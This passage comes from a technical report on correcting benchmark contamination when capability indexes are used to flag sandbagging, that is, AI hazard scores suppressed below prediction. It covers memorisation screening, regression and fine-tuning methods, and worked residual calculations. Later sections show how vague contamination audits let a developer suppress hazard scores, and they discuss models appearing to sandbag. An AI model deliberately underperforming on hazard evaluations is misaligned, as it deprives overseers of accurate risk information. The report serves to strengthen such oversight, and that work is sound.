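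The sample is also small. Mythos Preview scored 86.1% on the full benchmark without tools. If it scored about that on two independent sets of 100 items, the difference between the scores would have a standard error of 4.9 points. Pairing each item with its own variant reduces the standard error, but probably not enough to detect an inflation of 3 or 4 points.

Comparing Mythos Preview with two rival models makes the remix more informative than testing it alone. If Mythos Preview had gained much less on the remix than its rivals, its original score would probably have been more inflated than theirs. But the comparison can't reveal inflation that all three models share, and charts from public papers are likely to be in every developer's training data. The remix may also miss inflation that comes from having read a paper's discussion of a chart, because a model could then answer both the old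 question and the new one from memory.

For some benchmarks, writing a fair counterpart would take too much work. MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images, draws on exams, textbooks and quiz sites, and Anthropic found a large fraction of its images in the training data. Only the few questions based on charts and figures were easy to vary, and those don't represent the rest of the test, so Anthropic sensibly left the benchmark out of the system card. A reviewer who computes a capability index for Mythos Preview should also leave MMMU-Pro out of the reference models' indexes, or at least check that dropping it doesn't change their ranking.

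### Removing the items a model may have memorised

A reviewer can throw out the suspect items and rescore the rest instead of writing new ones. Anthropic did this for SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks), SWE-bench Multilingual (297) and SWE-bench Pro (731).

Anthropic had filtered the benchmarks out of its training data but still found signs of memorisation in all three. In one case the model derived, built and tested its own solution, then produced the reference solution's exact helper functions.

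To find such cases, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the gold patch (the original programmers' fix) and estimate the probability that the solution came from memory. The judge looked for code copied word for word where other approaches would have worked, and for distinctive comments that matched the original. Anthropic instructed it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would have produced. A simpler rule-based check flagged long comments copied from the gold patch. Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by every model, and dropped a task for all the models if any attempt at it was suspect.

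No single cutoff is obviously right, so Anthropic rescored the models at every cutoff from strict to lenient. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, apart from noise at the strictest cutoffs, which left fewer than about 30 tasks. A cutoff of 0.7 removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark and shrank its lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. On the full SWE-bench Verified, that lead was 13.1 points (93.9% against 80.8%).

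Anthropic used these data to test whether memorisation explained the improvement over its earlier models, but a reviewer can also use them to estimate roughly how inflated the score is. As Anthropic added the suspect tasks back, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about level. So the suspect tasks were hard for the older models, and Mythos Preview did better on them than its results elsewhere would suggest. Anthropic acknowledges that this pattern is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks.

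Suppose the whole 3.5 points on SWE-bench Verified came from Opus 4.6, which would then score 84.3% on the filtered tasks, a rise of 0.24 logits. A clean model at 93.9% should have risen by the same amount, to about 95.2%. Mythos Preview's score didn't rise, so its inflation relative to Opus 4.6 would be about 0.24 logits. This estimate covers only what the judge can detect, and memorisation isn't the only possible explanation for it. Only models that solve a task can produce a patch that resembles the gold patch. If Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a hard task without memorisation, the judge could have wrongly flagged its patch as memorised.

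False alarms like that also lower an honest model's score. If a clean model solves 400 of 500 tasks (80%) and the judge wrongly flags 40 of its solutions, removing those tasks leaves 360 of 460, or 78.3%. The reviewer would wrongly infer 1.7 points of inflation.

Anthropic says that dropping every task that any of the models may have memorised is conservative against Mythos Preview. Doing so is the fair way to compare the models, because they are all scored on the same tasks, but it isn't always conservative. When only an older model memorised a task, dropping it removes one of that model's successes and can't reduce Mythos Preview's lead.

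### What a weak judge can miss

The programmer kmdupr33 challenges this analysis in *anthropic-error*, a simulation posted on GitHub. The objection is that if the judge's probabilities are unreliable, a gain that comes entirely from memory can remain at every cutoff, so a lead across the whole range proves little.

The simulation has 500 tasks. The older model has an 80% chance of solving each one, and the judge gives each of its attempts a random probability of memorisation between 0.05 and 0.9. The newer model solves the same tasks plus half of those the older one missed, so it solves about 90%. These extra solutions represent memorised ones. To simulate a judge that partly detects memorisation, each gets a probability 0.1 to 0.65 higher than the older model's attempt, up to a maximum of 0.9. When kmdupr33 plots the scores against the cutoff, the newer model's lead hardly changes.

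However, the simulation filters each model by its own probabilities, while Anthropic dropped a suspect task for every model. This difference accounts for most of the result. Under the simulation's rule, dropping a task that the newer model memorised takes it out of the newer model's total but leaves it in the older model's total as a failure. Even a perfect judge would leave the newer model with 400 of 450 tasks, or 88.9%, against 400 of 500 for the older one. Nearly all of the false lead would survive. With Anthropic's rule, the same simulated data give a very different picture on average:

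| Cutoff | Lead when each model has its own filter | Lead when both models face the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (all tasks) | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.8 | 9.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 9.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.4 | 9.1 | 1.8 |

A lead that came from memorization would have shrunk steadily as the filter got stricter. The lead in Anthropic's chart shrank much less, so the simulation doesn't undermine the chart.

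The objection is still right in principle. If the judge's probabilities had nothing to do with memorisation, the filter would remove tasks at random and a false lead of 10 points would stay the same at every cutoff. Sweeping the cutoff protects against choosing a bad one, but not against a judge that fails to detect memorised work. A judge can miss memorisation when a model remembers how a bug was fixed but writes the fix in its own words, or when it remembers only the name that the hidden tests require.

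At the 0.7 cutoff, Mythos Preview's lead on SWE-bench Verified was still at least 9.6 points on at least 85% of the tasks, equivalent to 8.2 points on the full benchmark. Memory could explain the whole original lead of 13.1 points only if the judge missed roughly 60% or more of the memorised solutions. That seems unlikely for word-for-word copying but quite possible for looser recall. Anthropic gives no detection rate in its contamination section. It could measure one by training a copy of the model on some of the gold patches and checking how many of the resulting solutions the judge flags.

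Anthropic's strongest argument, which doesn't depend on the judge, is that Mythos Preview made similar gains on internal coding benchmarks that aren't in any training corpus. If so, the improvement is mostly real. Outsiders can't check this, because the contamination section gives no internal scores. Even if it's true, contamination could still inflate the public scores by a few points, which is a large difference on the logit scale when the score is near 94%.

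When a task requires tools, evaluators can look for remembered answers without a judge by taking the tools away. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search tools. It still scored 24.0% when Anthropic removed the tools and the model's thinking time, but some of its responses were long and showed deduction. Of the short responses, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation.

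The recall formula from earlier in the report converts that limit into a bound on the inflation. If Mythos Preview recalled 15.1% of the answers, and those questions were as hard for it as the rest, it would have scored 84.6% without recalling any. Under that assumption about difficulty, the inflation is at most 2.3 points, or 0.19 logits. It could be larger if the recalled answers belonged to questions that the model would otherwise have missed.

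Anthropic applies a harsher correction in a third case, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. It blocks websites known to discuss the questions, has another model check the transcripts for answers taken from such sites, and counts confirmed cases as wrong. This can overcorrect, because the model might have answered some of those questions correctly without the sites.

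### What later Claude system cards do

Anthropic's reports don't routinely include the SWE-bench screening. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, gives 95.5% for Mythos 5 on SWE-bench Verified and refers readers to the Mythos Preview card for the screening, which was done on an earlier model. The solutions have had more time to enter a newer model's training data, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that its score is inflated by the same amount.

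The June card relies more on tests that are too recent to have leaked. Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after Anthropic had collected almost all of the model's training data. Anthropic also used the 71 problems from March and April 2026 in ArXivMath, which turns recent research papers into problems every month. On these, Mythos 5 scored 78.5%, GPT-5.5 71.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.8%. If a reviewer also has scores like these for the reference models, the reviewer can enter them in the capability index without correcting for exposure.

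New tests can soon become contaminated too, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives June 2026 as the models' knowledge cutoff, so the March and April problems could have been in their training data. A line fitted to models tested on one month's problems also needs an adjustment for difficulty before it can be used with scores from another month.

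The September card has headings for SWE-bench Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal, but no longer for SWE-bench Verified, GPQA or CharXiv, and it has no heading on contamination. In June, Anthropic called GPQA saturated and said it planned to stop reporting it. Replacing old benchmarks removes one source of inflation but leaves the reviewer with fewer scores to compare with those of older models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the safety chapters of the November card for the next pair of models and also has no heading on benchmark contamination, though capability scores aren't its subject.

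### Looking for a shift between two benchmarks

A reviewer with nothing but published scores can check whether a model does better on one benchmark than its score on a related one predicts. In their test of AIME 2025 against MATH-500, Zhang and colleagues assume that each score is a sigmoid function of the computing power used in pretraining. If so, both logits are straight-line functions of the same quantity, and one logit is a straight-line function of the other. They fitted

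$$\text{logit}(\text{AIME 2025}) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(\text{MATH-500}) + \gamma N$$

where *N* is 1 for models released after 6 February 2025, when the exam's questions became public, and 0 for earlier ones. Inflation from leaked exam questions would make γ positive. To avoid comparing weak old models with strong new ones, Zhang and colleagues kept only models in the range of MATH-500 scores that both groups covered. That left 90 models, with a positive γ and a p-value of 0.15.

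A p-value of 0.15 means that if newer models had no advantage, a shift at least this far from zero would turn up by chance about 15% of the time. This doesn't show that there was no inflation. In a two-sided test, the estimate is about 1.44 standard errors above zero, and the 95% interval extends from slightly below zero to 2.4 times the estimate. With a hypothetical estimate of 0.3 logits, the interval would run from −0.11 to 0.71. For a model whose honest score would be 50%, that ranges from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 17.

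The test also had little chance of detecting a shift of the size it found. If the true γ were 1.44 standard errors, a study this precise would get a p-value below 0.05 only about 30% of the time. The result makes very large inflation unlikely but provides little evidence about whether there is a modest amount.

A leak in both benchmarks could hide from even a very large study. If leaks raise the newer models' logits by L_A on AIME 2025 and by L_M on MATH-500, compared with the older models, the regression estimates

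$$\gamma = L_A - \beta L_M$$

With β = 1 and a gain of 0.4 logits on each exam, γ is zero, but an index built from the two exams would still be 0.4 too high. This case is realistic, because developers that train hard on competition maths would probably raise both scores. The partner benchmark should be hard to leak or practise for, such as a private test.

Real progress can cause the opposite error, because it is faster in some subjects than in others. Zhang and colleagues estimated that, between the start and end of their data, the best score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems, but from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Predicting the maths score from the knowledge score would therefore give newer models a large positive shift, and a reviewer who treated all of it as inflation would subtract real improvements in reasoning.

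The regression gives an average for a group of models, and its precision comes from the size of the group. For a single model, the equivalent estimate is its distance above the line fitted to the others. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so for a model scoring around 50%, the choice of questions alone gives that distance a standard error of about 0.37 logits, and only very large inflation would stand out. A reviewer can learn more by comparing several pairs of benchmarks and checking whether the same model is above the line in most of them.

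### Giving every model the same practice

None of these comparisons deals well with test-task training, which can raise a model's scores on old items, new items and related benchmarks together. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt couldn't remove the test-task training that newer models had already had, so they gave all the models a large amount of the same training before comparing them.

The newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K almost disappeared, because the older models gained much more from the practice. The newer models had probably had plenty of it already.

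To estimate the inflation in one model, a reviewer would collect practice tasks in the benchmark's format, remove any that match test items, and fine-tune the reviewed model and the reference models on the rest until their scores stop rising. Suppose Model X scores 80% before this practice, and reference models trained with the same computing power score 70%. After equal practice, Model X scores 82% and the reference models score 79%. Its lead has shrunk from 10 points to 3, so about 7 points of the original lead came from earlier practice.

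This requires the models' weights, or a service that fine-tunes a copy of each model under comparable conditions. Outsiders can do it with open models. The developer of a closed frontier model could run the training on its own models, but would need its competitors' cooperation to include theirs. A reviewer who can only send prompts can put a few worked examples before each question, which helps a model with the format but does not replace training on thousands of tasks.

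The method has two other weaknesses. First, practice doesn't erase memorised test answers. In the experiment by Kocyigit and Yildirim, the advantage from leaked items seemed to fade, but later training on clean problems brought it back. Model X could therefore stay ahead after equal practice because the benchmark leaked, and the reviewer would mistake that part of its lead for ability. Second, fine-tuning can damage a model that has already been through careful post-training. If Model X gets worse while the reference models improve, its lead shrinks for reasons unrelated to earlier practice.

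Even a clean result overstates inflation somewhat, because it includes any skill that carries over to hazard benchmarks. A reviewer could measure that part by scoring the models on the hazard benchmark before and after the practice, although for biology or cyberattacks this testing would have to follow the developer's security rules.

### Choosing a method

A reviewer who can only send prompts will usually learn most from a fresh counterpart to a benchmark, and can use the shift between benchmarks to decide which ones to test first. A developer can do much more because it has the model's full transcripts and weights. Adding the estimates together would be wrong because the same memorised answer may be counted twice, once in the drop on fresh items and once among the answers a judge flagged.

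| Method | Access needed | What it estimates | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh counterpart | Prompts to the reviewed and reference models, and new items | Gain on the old items that doesn't carry over to new ones | Too low after test-task training or if the new items are easier; too high if they are harder and the reviewer doesn't adjust |
| Removing suspect items | All the models' answers and the reference solutions | Gain on items that the judge recognises as memorised | Too low if the judge misses loose recall; too high if it flags honest solutions |
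| Test without tools | Prompts, with tools and thinking switched off | Upper limit on the share of remembered answers | Too high, because the model can work out some answers unaided |
| Shift between benchmarks | Published scores for many models | Excess score on one benchmark compared with another | Too low if both leaked; too high if real progress was faster on one |
| Equal practice | Weights or comparable fine-tuning for every model | Part of a model's lead that comes from test-task training | Too low for memorised answers; too high if the practice also helps on hazard tests |

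## Recomputing the prediction

A reviewer who knows roughly how inflated a general benchmark is can allow for it in four ways: drop the benchmark, replace its score with a corrected one, keep the score but subtract an uncertain amount from the index, or predict from private benchmarks only. The example is again Model X, whose reference models are assumed to be clean.

### Dropping the leaked benchmarks

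If we drop a benchmark, we don't have to estimate how much its score is inflated, so there is no deduction to dispute. Without the second and fourth benchmarks, Model X's index is the mean of the other two logits, (1.386 + 1.099)/2 = 1.242.

The reviewer needs to refit the line before using 1.242, because the old line was fitted to averages of four benchmarks and the two that remain may be harder or easier than the two removed. Suppose the reference models typically score 0.3 logits below their own four-benchmark index on the third benchmark, 0.3 above it on the fourth, and level with it on the first and second. Their average on the first and third is then 0.15 lower than their old index, so the refitted line has an intercept of −1.0 + 0.9 × 0.15 = −0.865. It gives Model X a predicted logit of −0.865 + 0.9 × 1.242 = 0.253, or 56.3%, and a residual of −0.373. The old line would have given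 a residual of −0.238. The difference is about half a standard deviation and is due entirely to comparing an average of two benchmarks with averages of four.

Refitting matters even more with an index like Epoch AI's. Ho and colleagues tied its scale to WinoGrande, so a reviewer who drops that benchmark has to choose another anchor, which changes every model's number. Dropping any other benchmark also shifts all the ability scores a little, because the fit estimates them together. The reviewer should therefore refit the index before refitting the hazard line.

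Ho and colleagues say that users can apply their method to a curated set of benchmarks or give more weight to the reliable ones. The main constraint is that the fit needs enough models with scores on enough of the same benchmarks. A new model may have only five scores, and dropping two would leave it with fewer than the four that Epoch AI requires.

Dropping a benchmark also loses information. A score reflects general ability plus the model's particular strengths and weaknesses on that test, and averaging over more tests cancels more of these test-specific effects. If they have a standard deviation of 0.4 logits, they add noise of 0.20 to an index of four benchmarks and 0.28 to an index of two. Going from four benchmarks to two then raises the standard deviation of the residuals from 0.25 to 0.31 (ignoring a slight flattening of the line), so a hazard score must fall 0.62 below the line,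 instead of 0.50, to be flagged.

Dropping the leaked benchmarks loses information that would have helped explain Model X's low hazard score. Its genuine results on those benchmarks, 75% and 82%, were weaker than its other two results would suggest. Without them, the predicted hazard score is 56.3%, compared with 53.7% when all four genuine scores are used. If the developer also trained on practice tasks like those in the first and third benchmarks, the scores on those two are inflated as well, and dropping the leaked benchmarks won't fix that.

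### Leave-one-out checks

A reviewer can drop each benchmark in turn, refit, and see how far the residual moves. This leave-one-out check needs no audit at all. For Model X's reported scores, with the same assumptions as above, it gives:

| Benchmark dropped | Residual | Standard deviation | Residual in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.564 | 0.25 | −2.26 |
| First | −0.629 | 0.27 | −2.32 |
| Second | −0.525 | 0.27 | −1.94 |
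| Third | −0.626 | 0.27 | −2.31 |
| Fourth | −0.476 | 0.27 | −1.76 |
| Second and fourth | −0.373 | 0.31 | −1.21 |

The flag depends on the second and fourth benchmarks, so those are the ones to audit first. The table isn't evidence that they leaked, because a model that did best on those two tests without contamination would produce the same numbers. Some of the change also comes from lost precision. Without the second benchmark, the residual would still be −2.10 standard deviations if the standard deviation had stayed at 0.25, so the flag disappears only because the reviewer has less data.

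*How good is Mythos?* (2026), an independent analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, did this kind of check by running Epoch AI's public code on scores from Anthropic's system card. The benchmarks shared by Epoch AI's index and the card gave an index of 160.35. The analyst distrusted SWE-bench Verified, partly because Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% means it solved more than half of the tasks OpenAI had found to be faulty. Replacing it with SWE-bench Pro and adding a few other benchmarks gave 161.5. That estimate was most sensitive to SWE-bench Pro, whose removal lowered the index by 0.9 points.

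In the first invented example, which used Epoch's scale, the line had a slope of 0.1 and the residuals had a standard deviation of 0.35. A change of 0.9 points would shift the predicted hazard logit by 0.09, about a quarter of a standard deviation. So even if SWE-bench Pro were worthless, dropping it could remove a flag only if the flag was borderline.

The 0.9 points include whatever real coding ability SWE-bench Pro measured, so they aren't an estimate of how much the benchmark inflated the index. There is some reason to suspect inflation, though. Reading from a chart in the system card, the analyst got a median memorisation probability of 42% for SWE-bench Pro and 35% for SWE-bench Verified. Either SWE-bench Pro had leaked more than people thought, or the judge's probabilities are unreliable.

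The analysis also mixes values from two sets of benchmarks, a flaw that refitting is meant to prevent and that its author acknowledges. Mythos Preview's 161.5 comes from the new set, while the other models' values still come from the old one. Changing the set moved the estimate by 1.15 points, more than dropping SWE-bench Pro did.

Mixing two versions of an index can distort the prediction more than using either version alone. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.2 on Epoch AI's index but only about 152.5 on Anthropic's version, which uses other benchmarks. On the invented line, that gap shifts the prediction by 0.27 logits, or about three quarters of a standard deviation. The analyst converted between the versions with a regression on the models that have scores on both, which put Mythos Preview at 161.

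### Correcting the score or the index

A reviewer with a good estimate of the inflation can correct the inflated scores instead of dropping them. The reference models are clean, so their scores and the line stay the same. Replacing Model X's two inflated scores with the estimated genuine ones lowers the index by 0.329, which gives the same predicted hazard score of 53.7% and residual of −0.268 as before.

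If the reference models also have scores on the fresh counterpart, it's simpler to refit using the fresh scores for every model. The reviewer then doesn't need to estimate the inflation.

A corrected score can be mistaken for a measured one. The estimate for the second benchmark had a standard error of 0.20 logits from the choice of questions alone, and uncertainty about the difficulty of the fresh items could easily raise that to 0.28. If the estimate for the fourth benchmark has the same standard error and the two errors are independent, the correction to the index has a standard error of √(0.28² + 0.28²)/4 = 0.10.

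The reviewer can carry that uncertainty forward by keeping the reported index and subtracting an inflation term *d*, which has an estimate and a standard error of its own:

$$\text{residual} = \text{logit}(H) - a - b\,(G - d)$$

With *d* at 0.329 ± 0.10, the residual is again −0.268. The uncertainty in *d* adds 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09 to the ordinary scatter, and because the two are independent, the combined standard deviation is

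$$\sqrt{0.25^2 + 0.09^2} = 0.27$$

The corrected residual is about −1.0 standard deviations. Leaving out the uncertainty would have given −1.07. The difference is small only because the audit was good.

An inflation term can also represent a leak that the audit could neither confirm nor rule out. Suppose the second benchmark definitely leaked and the fourth might have. If only the second leaked, the inflation is 0.159 and the residual is −1.68 standard deviations (with *d* treated as exact). If both leaked, the residual is −1.07. The flag goes away in both cases here. The reviewer should report both residuals, since their average would describe neither case.

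In an index that weights benchmarks by their precision, doubt about inflation lowers a benchmark's weight. The ordinary variance of 0.4² = 0.16 becomes about 0.24 when the reviewer adds 0.28² for the uncertain correction, so the leaked benchmark should count about two thirds as much as a clean one. As the doubt grows, the weight approaches zero, which is the same as dropping the benchmark. An inflation term is usually the best choice because it keeps the information the leaked benchmark still provides, whereas dropping the benchmark assumes the reviewer knows nothing about the size of the inflation. The reviewer also has to apply the new weights to the reference models and then refit again.

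Treating the reference models as clean is a strong assumption. Equal inflation in all the models cancels out, so *d* should be Model X's inflation minus the average inflation of its references. If the references were inflated by more than about 0.26 on average, the difference would fall below 0.07 and the flag would return. In the invented audit record, nobody had tested 12 of the 20 reference models, so a reviewer who lifts the flag should say how much undetected inflation in those 12 would bring it back.

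### Predicting from private benchmarks

Private benchmarks avoid most leaks because their items have never been on the web. Developers are in the best position to use them. According to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method behind Anthropic's version of the index can place a model on the scale using any subset of benchmarks. Anthropic could therefore recompute the index without any public benchmarks.

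An outside reviewer would find this harder, because the reference models need scores on the same private tests, and no developer is likely to have run its internal tests on all its competitors' models. Private tests don't rule out test-task training either, since the people who build a company's tests may work next to the people who train its models. An independent evaluator's tests are safer, although running them through a developer's service may show the developer the questions.

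Readers also can't check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem in a review where METR had a lot of access. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made the redactions, and a residual calculated from private scores would need the same kind of disclosure.

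There may also be only one or two suitable tests. With the noise assumed above, an index built on a single private benchmark raises the standard deviation of the residuals from 0.25 to 0.40. A hazard score would then have to fall 0.80 below the line to be flagged, so Model X's shortfall of 0.564 wouldn't be flagged. New tests are hard to place on a common scale. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

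So private benchmarks are more useful for checking the public prediction than for replacing it. If they also predict a hazard score of about 54% for Model X, they support the correction. If they predict 61%, as the uncorrected public scores did, the correction is probably too large and the shortfall needs another explanation.

### How much inflation would explain the gap

Reviewers can also calculate how much inflation it would take to change the verdict, which doesn't require an estimate of the actual inflation. Model X's uncorrected residual is −0.564 and the limit is −0.50, so the residual would have to rise by 0.064 to lift the flag. That corresponds to inflation of 0.064/0.9 = 0.07 in the index. Bringing the residual to zero would take inflation of 0.564/0.9 = 0.63.

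Lowering the average of four benchmarks by 0.07 logits requires lowering one of them by 0.28, which on the fourth benchmark is a drop from 90% to 87%. Correcting for three percentage points of inflation on that test would be enough to remove the flag, and the experiments with leaked items often found more inflation than that. So Model X's flag was weak, and a reviewer could have known this before any audit.

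Explaining the whole gap is much harder. If the second and fourth benchmarks account for all of it, each score has to fall by about 1.25 logits, so Model X's genuine scores would be 62% and 72%, not the reported 85% and 90%. If the leaked items were as hard as the rest, the model would need to have memorised about 61% of the items on the second benchmark and 64% on the fourth, even with perfect recall.

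The audit found that 40% of the second benchmark's items were in the training data. Even if the model recalled all of them perfectly, that would account for a rise only from 75% to 85%. The audit therefore supports a developer's claim that contamination explains why the model was flagged, but not that it explains the entire shortfall, unless the leaked items were unusually hard.

Publishing both thresholds is useful even when no audit is possible. If lifting a flag required inflation of 0.63, and the model's only benchmarks were public multiple-choice tests on which it scored 95%, the reader could judge how plausible that much inflation was. The reviewer should calculate the thresholds with the ordinary standard deviation of 0.25, before adding any uncertainty about the correction, because that uncertainty can lift a flag without any evidence of inflation.

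### When a vague audit lifts the flag

Suppose a developer says only that some benchmark data may have entered the training set. The reviewer has no reason to pick any particular correction, so they leave the estimate of *d* at zero and, to be fair, give it a standard error of 0.15. The combined standard deviation is now 0.284. Model X's residual of −0.564 becomes −1.98 standard deviations, so the model is no longer flagged, even though nobody has found a leaked question.

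The effect gets worse as the audit gets vaguer. The table keeps Model X's estimated correction at 0.329, so the predicted hazard score is always 53.7%, and varies only the standard error:

| Standard error of the correction | Combined standard deviation | Lowest hazard score that escapes a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 41.3% |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 40.5% |
| 0.30 | 0.37 | 35.7% |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 29.3% |

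With a standard error of 0.50, a developer could suppress an honest score from 54% to 30% and still pass. Each step in this calculation is statistically correct, but the developer controls how much the reviewer can find out, and the less it discloses, the more it can suppress the score.

One remedy is to report the residual both with and without the correction, along with the evidence for the correction. Model X's residual would be listed as −2.26 uncorrected and −1.0 corrected, based on a search of the training data and fresh counterparts for two benchmarks. The vague developer's would be listed as −2.26 uncorrected and −1.98 with an allowance for unmeasured inflation, which leaves most of it unexplained.

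A firmer remedy is to cap the allowance for a correction that the developer hasn't documented, and to leave its uncertainty out of the standard deviation. With a cap of 0.05 on the index, the residual becomes −0.564 + 0.045 = −0.519, or −2.08 standard deviations, so the score is still flagged. If the developer then supplies the search results and the fresh scores, the reviewer applies the full 0.329 and removes the flag.

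The reviewer should set the cap before seeing the hazard scores, by judging how many needless flags are acceptable. The cap will sometimes be unfair, for example to a small developer that built on someone else's base model and cannot search the original training data. Its model could keep a flag that a full audit would have lifted. That seems worth accepting as long as a flag leads only to questions and not to a penalty, because without a cap the method would stop working for the developers who disclose least.

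The choice among the four corrections needs a rule for the same reason. Dropping the benchmarks gives Model X a residual of −1.21 standard deviations, replacing the scores gives −1.07 and adding an inflation term gives −1.0. These are close enough that the choice doesn't matter for Model X. But when the methods disagree about whether to flag a model, a reviewer who picks one after seeing the results can reach either verdict. It's better to name the main method in advance and report the others as checks.

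### Training compute as a predictor that can't leak

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Leaked test questions can't inflate it, and a reviewer could fit hazard scores to the logarithm of compute without using general benchmarks. The prediction would be rougher, since predictions from compute had larger errors than those from a combination of benchmarks in the tests by Pimpale and colleagues. There are good reasons to think compute predicts hazard scores less accurately for current models.

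One is that developers keep getting more out of the same compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes as Anthropic's chief science officer that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Ho and colleagues put a number on an earlier part of this trend with the formula

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where *C* is ability on their scale, *F* is training compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, and found that *b* rose by about 0.3 a year at the frontier. A model trained a year after its reference models with the same compute would therefore be about 0.3 units more capable than the line assumes. That is more than half of the frontier's total yearly gain of 0.55. The predicted hazard score would be too low, and a suppressed score could pass as normal.

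Adding the release date to the regression would account for the average rate of progress, but that rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, but their estimates range from no fall to fiftyfold. Training efficiency also varies between developers. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on statements by its co-founder Sam McCandlish. If so, a line fitted to other companies' models would give predictions for Claude that are too low.

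The other reason is that outsiders mostly have to guess the compute. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Claude Opus 4 models and now thinks that several of them were probably below 10²⁶. By Ho and colleagues' formula, a threefold overestimate of compute adds 0.168 × ln 3 = 0.18 units of ability, or about four months of frontier progress. The overestimate raises the predicted hazard score, so an honest score looks too low, just as it does when a benchmark has leaked.

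Pretraining loss would capture some of the algorithmic progress that compute misses. It measures how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of training, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures and proposed using the measure to compare developers. Kaplan agrees that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at science problems and code.

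That omission is large. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives the figures from Kaplan's comparison of loss with Anthropic's version of the capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A line based on loss would predict the same hazard score for GPT-4o and o1, which are 15.5 index points apart. At the slope of 0.1 in the first invented example, those points correspond to 1.55 logits, or more than four standard deviations. GPT-4.5 would get the highest prediction of the four and would probably look as if it were sandbagging compared with o3.

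Loss is also hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that it varies with the training data and with the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that developers could game it. Leaks can affect loss too, because copies of the test documents can end up in the training data as easily as benchmark questions can.

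Scale is more useful when combined with benchmark scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared two common ways of extracting abilities from scores. Factor models, developed by psychologists for human test results, ignore the size of the language models, so the main ability they extract largely reflects size. Observational scaling laws, which use a few principal components of the scores to predict results on new tasks, ignore measurement error and overfit to the particular benchmarks. In Kearns's structured capabilities model, size helps to determine ability, and scores depend on ability and measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

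If a capability index mostly reflects size, residual reviewers have another reason to expect looser predictions among frontier models of similar size. If a leak raises one benchmark score far above what a model's size and other scores imply, a fit with a measurement-error term can treat part of the excess as error instead of ability. It can't do this when practice has raised all the scores together, and a real algorithmic advance would look much the same.

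How much weight to give an estimate based on compute and release date depends on how precise the audit is. Suppose that estimate of Model X's index has a standard error of 0.50, and the estimate from the corrected benchmarks has a standard error of 0.10. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared standard error gives the one from compute and release date about 4% of the total weight, so including it makes little difference. If the audit is so imprecise that the benchmark estimate also has a standard error of 0.50, the two deserve equal weight, and the combined estimate still has a standard error of 0.35.

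## Deciding what the remaining gap means

Correcting for the two leaked benchmarks removes Model X's flag. Other models will still be far below the line after a correction, and sometimes the developer and the reviewer will disagree about how large it should be. More testing helps in both cases, because inflated general scores and suppressed hazard scores leave different patterns in a model's other results.

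### Comparing hazard tests with harmless private ones

A model with inflated general scores will do worse than those scores predict on every clean test, including tests that have nothing to do with weapons or hacking. If the developer suppressed only the hazard scores, the model will do as well on a harmless private test as its general scores predict. The reviewer therefore needs harmless tests with unpublished questions, and scores on them for both the reviewed model and the reference models.

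Suppose the reference models' scores *P* on one such test follow

$$\text{logit}(P) = -0.5 + 0.8G$$

with a residual standard deviation of 0.2. Model X's reported index of 1.604 predicts a score of 68.6%, and its corrected index of 1.275 predicts 62.7%. On the logit scale, the predictions are 0.8 × 0.329 = 0.263 apart, or 1.3 standard deviations. That isn't much. A reviewer who went with whichever prediction was closer to the actual score would be wrong about one time in four.

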